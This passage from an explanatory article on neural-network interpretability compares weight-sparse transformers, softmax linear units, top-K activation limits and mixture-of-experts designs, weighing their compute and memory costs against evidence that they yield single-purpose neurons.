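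A designer could save memory by keeping one weight in 1,000 nonzero instead. The width would grow only about threefold, but each neuron would have about three times as many connections, and the circuits would probably become more tangled. Adding layers would avoid this problem, but the scaling experiments varied only the width and kept the number of layers constant.

Some limits may also remain even with better engineering. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be very large even if everything goes well, and they think capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

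### Sparse and dense models with the same loss

The natural way to isolate the effect of reduced sharing on model size is to compare the number of nonzero weights in a sparse and a dense model with the same loss. Research on scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, includes this comparison at moderate sparsity.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 versions of the text model T5 with between 1.3 million and 85 million nonzero weights. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training until none, 50, 75 or 87.5 per cent were zero. Their results fit the formula

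*L* = (*a*(1 − *S*)ᵇ + *c*) · *N*⁻ᵈ + (a term for the amount of data) + (a constant)

where *S* is the share of weights that are zero, *N* is the number of nonzero weights, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fitted numbers. Sparsity multiplies the part of the loss that depends on size by a constant factor, so it is worth the same relative increase in size for small and large models.

The table shows results for a model with *N* nonzero weights. The compute figures compare it with a dense model that reaches the same loss on the same data, and they follow from the training schedule Frantar and colleagues used.

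| | 50% zeros | 75% zeros | 87.5% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a dense model with the same loss | 1.59*N* | 2.16*N* | 2.63*N* |
| Entries in the sparse model, including zeros | 2*N* | 4*N* | 8*N* |
| Relative compute to train, if hardware skips zeros | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| Relative compute to run, if hardware skips zeros | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Relative compute for either, if hardware doesn't | 1.26 | 1.85 | 3.04 |

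At these levels of sparsity, the sparse models perform better than dense models with the same number of nonzero weights. They look less efficient only when we also count the zeros. However, the models weren't designed to be interpretable, and Frantar and colleagues didn't check whether their neurons had single purposes. With 87.5 per cent zeros, a neuron that takes input from 1,000 channels still has 125 connections on average, which leaves plenty of room for it to serve several purposes.

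The advantage also levels off. Frantar and colleagues cite earlier experiments on a DeepMind language model in which the largest advantage was 2.5-fold, with 90 per cent of the weights set to zero. When they kept only one weight in 64 nonzero, the results were sometimes slightly worse than at lower sparsity, which they attribute to imperfect pruning and training.

Some of the advantage of sparse weights seems to come from the freedom to choose where the nonzero weights go. In a T5 model with 75 per cent zeros, a nonzero weight was worth 2.16 dense weights if the zeros could be anywhere, but only 1.62 if every group of four weights had to contain three zeros. Hardware handles regular patterns like this more easily, so making sparse models faster can also make them less capable.

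Some of the advantage may come from weights that were removed during training. Jin and colleagues trained models with 20 to 80 per cent of their weights set to zero and found that the loss depended on the average number of weights over training. Each sparse model had about the same loss as a dense model of that average size. At 80 per cent zeros, the final model was half the size of the equivalent dense one, and the two would have needed the same training compute on hardware that could skip zeros. On the hardware Jin and colleagues used, the sparse models needed up to five times as much.

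This rule can't hold for models as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues. Their models had about a quarter of their weights on average during training, so by the rule they should match dense models a quarter of their full size. The penalty would then be about fourfold, even counting every zero weight, rather than 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Removing the weights rapidly also gave a similar loss, which contradicts the rule, so starting dense evidently adds little when almost all the weights are eventually removed.

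The reported penalty gives only a rough idea of how many dense weights each nonzero weight replaces. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the hardware processes every zero, a penalty of 100 to 1,000 means that each nonzero weight replaces one to ten dense weights. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the model they tested from Gao and colleagues as only about 99 per cent sparse, so about one weight in 100 is nonzero. With the same penalty, each nonzero weight would then replace between a tenth of a dense weight and one. The first case suggests that less sharing doesn't increase the number of nonzero weights required, while the second suggests that it could increase that number up to tenfold.

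Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Gao and colleagues matched sparse and dense models by loss to compare their circuits, not the number of nonzero weights they needed. A direct test would compare those numbers at equal loss, with around one in 1,000 of the sparse model's weights nonzero, and would also measure how many features each neuron serves. Even then, a poor choice of connections could make the sparse model perform worse than it could.

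### Cheaper ways to train them

Some of the penalty comes from unoptimised software. Drori writes in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that his training code ran about three times as fast as the code Gao and colleagues released. Gao and colleagues also made the step that selects the largest values much faster by searching for a cut-off instead of sorting the whole list.

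Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip zeros if every group of four weights contains at least two. This could at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got a smaller speedup. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU software that makes training more efficient by using zeros in the activations rather than in the weights.

Starting from a finished dense model can save compute too. Frantar and colleagues needed at least four times as much data to train image models with 50 or 75 per cent zero weights from scratch as to reach the same loss by sparsifying a trained dense model, not counting the dense model's own training data. With 87.5 per cent zeros, they needed about 2.5 times as much. Starting from a dense model may not help interpretability, though, because the circuits in vision transformers that Zhang pruned after training had fewer connections but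 no fewer nodes.

Gao and colleagues think the problems with gradients, optimiser memory and gradual pruning can be solved, but don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They hope to build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. For the most advanced models, they suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one on a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would require much less compute than reproducing everything the dense model can do.

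## Can wide layers or many small experts make single-purpose neurons cheaper?

Weight-sparse transformers need a lot of compute, partly because chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. Another approach keeps the weights dense, makes the layers much wider and activates only a few neurons for each token. With more neurons, each feature can have its own neuron, and limiting how many are active makes the network less likely to spread a feature across many of them.

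The residual stream can stay narrow in this design. Its features still overlap, but this causes little error when few are present at once. The network therefore uses superposition to store features but not in the neurons that compute with them. The connections still aren't simple, because thousands of neurons are connected through a few hundred channels, which leaves interference weights.

### Softmax linear units

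An early attempt made neurons compete with each other but didn't add any. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get by far the largest shares. Multiplying each neuron's input by its share makes its activation depend on the other neurons in the layer. Four neurons with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) keep roughly those values, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, but one spread over many neurons shrinks.

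On its own, this function seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. With an extra normalisation step after the activation function, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the new design increased the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the ordinary version.

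However, the normalisation step probably allowed superposition to return. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so features that SoLU has shrunk can become large again when no single neuron dominates. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". In an informal, unblinded check, one of them sorted about a thousand of its activations and found that weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after normalisation than before. They suspect that many features the model needs are hidden in this way, and that these features may be harder to study than in an ordinary model.

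They also lost confidence in their measure of interpretability after publication, because a neuron's strongest activations can have one meaning while its weaker ones have several.

Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features that were spread across several neurons, and recovered when normalisation restored them. This is circumstantial evidence that networks of this width benefit from superposition. But the experiment never gave the suppressed features their own neurons, so it doesn't show what would happen in a wider network.

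### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues combined extra width with a strict limit on how many neurons can be active at once. They trained small five-layer transformers with 256 residual channels on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then keeps the *K* largest and sets the rest to zero.

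Their 35 models covered seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and five values of *K*: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit. The model they studied in detail had 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active at a time, or about one in 1,000. Its five layers had 40,960 neurons in total, which all read from and wrote to the same 256 channels.

To score interpretability, another language model wrote a description of each neuron based on the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used only this description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over 100 neurons from each model.

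| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the dense model 32 times as wide raised the score by only 0.10 on its own, and limiting activity at that width raised it by another 0.20. Korznikov and colleagues also looked at 20 randomly chosen neurons in the sparse model and found a specific meaning for each, such as verbs of planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

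As with the SoLU test, the score is less informative about a neuron's weak activations, because the new passages that activated the neuron came disproportionately from its stronger ones. But this model has fewer ways to represent features undetected, since the limit sets all but eight activations to exactly zero and no later step can restore them.

The circuits for individual predictions were small too. After a prompt about a hungry boy who goes looking for something to do, the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. Eleven neurons on their own kept 95 per cent of that probability, and removing them from the full model left 20 per cent. Some of the eleven respond to words in the prompt, some respond to the character's hunger, and others make "eat" more likely. Across 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept 95 per cent of the probability, and the median was 12.

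A small circuit wasn't always the only way the model could reach an answer. For one prompt, three neurons alone kept 96 per cent of the probability of "mirror", but removing those three still left about 90 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues set the neurons outside a circuit to zero, as Drori did with weight-sparse models. This disrupts their model less because a typical neuron in it is already zero on almost every token, but a circuit could still work differently once the other active neurons are set to zero.

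### How much extra width does sparsity need?

The sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues also report that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width. This second figure comes from a formula they fitted to the losses of all 35 models:

*L* = 1.696 · *M*^−0.038 · *K*^−0.015

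*M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. The loss falls as either *M* or *K* increases, so a wider layer can make up for fewer active neurons. Since 0.015/0.038 is about 0.4, dividing *K* by some number requires multiplying the width by that number to the power of 0.4 to keep the loss the same. Going from 64 active neurons to eight therefore requires a layer 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as wide.

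The two figures differ because they start from different models. The 2.3 comes from comparing two sparse models, one with 64 active neurons and one with eight. The eight comes from comparing a sparse model with a dense one, in which all 1,024 neurons may be active. If we count them all as active, going from 1,024 to eight divides *K* by 128, and the formula gives 128^0.4, or about 7, which is close to the measured 8. This is only a rough check, because a ReLU already turns off many neurons in a dense layer. Eight is the relevant figure for replacing a dense layer with single-purpose neurons, and most of that increase occurs before the number of active neurons gets down to 64.

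The 2.3 is also uncertain. Combining the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives a range of 1.9 to 3.0. For the main sparse model, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.44, while the measured loss was 1.466. Loss changes so slowly with width that closing this gap would take about 1.6 times as many neurons. All 35 models also used the same random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

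The experiment's small scale is a bigger limitation. Korznikov and colleagues note that their neurons represent sentence patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that models this small can't represent features such as world knowledge or abstract reasoning. Based on the toy models, rare facts about the world should benefit most from sharing. A model trained on ordinary text could therefore need much more than eight times the width.

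### Compressing single-purpose neurons into shared ones

Korznikov and colleagues then ran the process in reverse to see how single-purpose neurons turn into shared ones. They distilled one layer of the sparse model into a dense layer with 1,024 neurons, which means they trained the dense layer to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The copy was good but imperfect, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

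They measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity of each dense neuron. These figures are consistent, because if each of 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 dense ones, and there are only an eighth as many dense neurons, each dense neuron must be used by about 160 sparse ones on average.

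The four strongest influences on one dense neuron were sparse neurons for unrelated patterns:

- body parts after "own"
- verbs after "they"
- "again" or "in" after "together"
- expressions of time after "upon"

The figure of 150 may be too high because eight sparse neurons are active on every token. When a dense neuron is active at the same time as one of them, another of the eight may be responsible. The weights provide separate evidence of mixing. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons associated with each dense neuron, counting those with a stronger association more heavily. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's own weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

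Sparse neurons that were often active together also seemed to use more of the same dense neurons. But in the toy models of superposition, features often took perpendicular directions if they occurred together. The two results may not conflict, because the method behind the first result would find an overlap between any two neurons active on the same tokens, even if they had nothing else in common.

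A model with known neurons is also a good test of the tools for untangling dense models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the same sparse layer, giving each a dictionary of the right size and the right number of active entries. They compared each real neuron's output direction with the closest one in the dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder. The tools recovered the neurons only approximately even under these favourable conditions, which is an argument for training single-purpose neurons from the start.

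### Running only the neurons that are needed

The sparse layer takes a lot of compute because it has to calculate all 8,192 activations before it can choose the eight neurons that stay active. Each neuron has 256 input weights, so this takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token. The output side adds only about 2,000 more if the hardware skips inactive neurons. The dense layer with the same loss needs 0.5 million in total. In this design, single-purpose neurons therefore require eight times the stored weights and about four times the compute.

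A mixture of experts avoids most of this work. A small network called a router scores the experts, and only the highest-scoring experts run.

Running each neuron only when its feature is present could remove the main reason for sharing neurons, according to *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025). A dense layer does the same work whether or not a feature is present, so a neuron dedicated to a rare feature wastes compute almost all the time. Running it only when needed avoids that waste, but its weights still take up memory.

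Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea with the ReLU toy model of superposition. A dense version had 20 dimensions for 100 features. Three others split the 20 dimensions equally among 4, 10 and 20 experts, of which 1, 2 and 5 respectively ran on each input. As the number of experts increased, the network represented fewer features per dimension and so had less superposition.

The dense version still had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although its lead shrank as the number of experts increased. The models in this comparison had roughly the same number of stored weights, but the mixtures used only four or five dimensions per input. Chaudhari and colleagues instead held the number of active dimensions constant, in even smaller networks with two or three features, and found that adding experts reduced the average loss. So in these toy models, mixtures used active dimensions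 more efficiently than dense models did, but stored weights less efficiently.

These experts were far from single-purpose. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if its direction barely overlaps with those of other features, even if it is spread over several neurons. Even by this looser standard, 461 of 1,000 experts had no monosemantic feature, although each had ten dimensions. Assigning each expert its own group of features at the start of training reduced the number of such experts to 335.

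Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture with no superposition, in which every possible combination of features has its own expert. With 100 features and up to five present at once, this would take about 75 million experts. Such single-purpose components are clearly possible, but they would require storing impractically many weights, so a practical design has to build combinations from reusable parts.

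### Single-purpose neurons in real mixtures of experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for single-purpose neurons in 12 dense and mixture-of-experts language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and code elements, they tested how well a simple classifier could detect the concept from the activations of one to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that concept may have a neuron of its own.

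In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often did almost as well as a larger group, while dense models needed more neurons. The difference was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. It also appeared between OLMoE and the dense model OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, though OLMoE uses only 1 billion per token, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

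However, the method favours mixtures in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and reported the best result, so they had many small groups of neurons to choose from. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent it. If the router sends an expert mostly LaTeX, a neuron that responds to brackets could look like a detector for LaTeX brackets because the router has already filtered out most other text.

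A neuron that perfectly separates verbs from other words in the test data may not be single-purpose, because it could still respond to something unrelated in other data. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other research, write that the active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic.

Herbst and colleagues argue that a whole expert may be a better unit to interpret than a neuron. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects such as biology. An expert could have one overall purpose even if some of its neurons have several. Experts would be much larger than the single-purpose neurons in the original argument, so a model would need fewer of them, but each would be harder to understand in detail.

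### Experts with one neuron each

If experts are small enough, choosing an expert is the same as choosing a neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built language models in which every expert is one neuron. The main difficulty is finding the right few among more than 100,000 neurons without scoring each one separately.

The design solves this by arranging the neurons in grids. In a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, the router calculates one score for each row and one for each column, and a neuron's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The router calculates 200 scores this way instead of 10,000. The eight best neurons must be in the eight best rows and the eight best columns, so the router compares only 64 combinations. A layer has 16 such grids and runs eight neurons from each, or 128 in total.

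A chosen neuron multiplies the residual stream by its input weights, scales the result by its score and adds it to the stream along its output direction. It has no activation function, and adding a ReLU raised the models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to 21.1. Choosing the neurons apparently provides enough nonlinearity.

The table compares the resources used by the two designs with those used by dense layers. The first two rows are from models with the same loss. The last two are from Schug's experiments, on models with 896 residual channels that are matched for width and depth but not for loss. The multiplication counts apply only if the hardware skips inactive neurons in the two sparse designs.

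| Layer | Neurons | Active per token | Stored weights | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 256 channels | 1,024 | No limit | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Korznikov and colleagues, sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 4.2 million | 2.1 million |
| Dense, 896 channels | 2,304 | No limit | 4.1 million | 4.1 million |
| Schug, one neuron per expert | 160,000 | 128 | 287 million | 0.75 million |

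With 896 channels, the layer with tiny experts stores about 70 times as many weights as the dense layer but does less than a fifth as many multiplications. Choosing which neurons to run takes more than twice as many multiplications as running them. Scoring all 160,000 neurons separately, as Korznikov and colleagues' sparse layer does, would take 143 million multiplications.

This design uses only 200 row and column scores to determine when 10,000 neurons run, so neurons in the same row or column can't be chosen independently. Schug found that they tended to run together in a small model. Even if each feature has its own neuron, features still share these scores, so one feature can make an unrelated feature's neuron in the same row more likely to run.

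Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters at four compute budgets, comparing the new design with two kinds of dense layer, a mixture of 16 larger experts, and PEER, an earlier design with one neuron per expert. Schug reports that the new design improved perplexity across the budgets. This is good evidence that a model can have a huge number of rarely used neurons without needing more compute to reach a given performance. However, the budgets were small, and the new design may take longer to train for the same number of operations, because it has to fetch the weights of 128 scattered neurons for every token, which current chips do inefficiently.

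The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories and compared the sets of neurons that ran on different tokens. Names used similar sets, as did punctuation marks, and the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. But for some words, such as "wore", even the words with the most similar sets had no apparent connection to them. Schug also replaced the neurons chosen for a prompt such as "The turtle was" with those chosen for a different noun. This only moderately shifted the prediction towards the other noun's usual adjective.

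These tests concern groups of neurons, and a group can have a clear role even if each of its neurons belongs to many unrelated groups. Korznikov and colleagues scored individual neurons, but Schug didn't, so there is no direct evidence that the design that saves compute has single-purpose neurons. The design with the best evidence for them needs about four times the compute of a dense layer.
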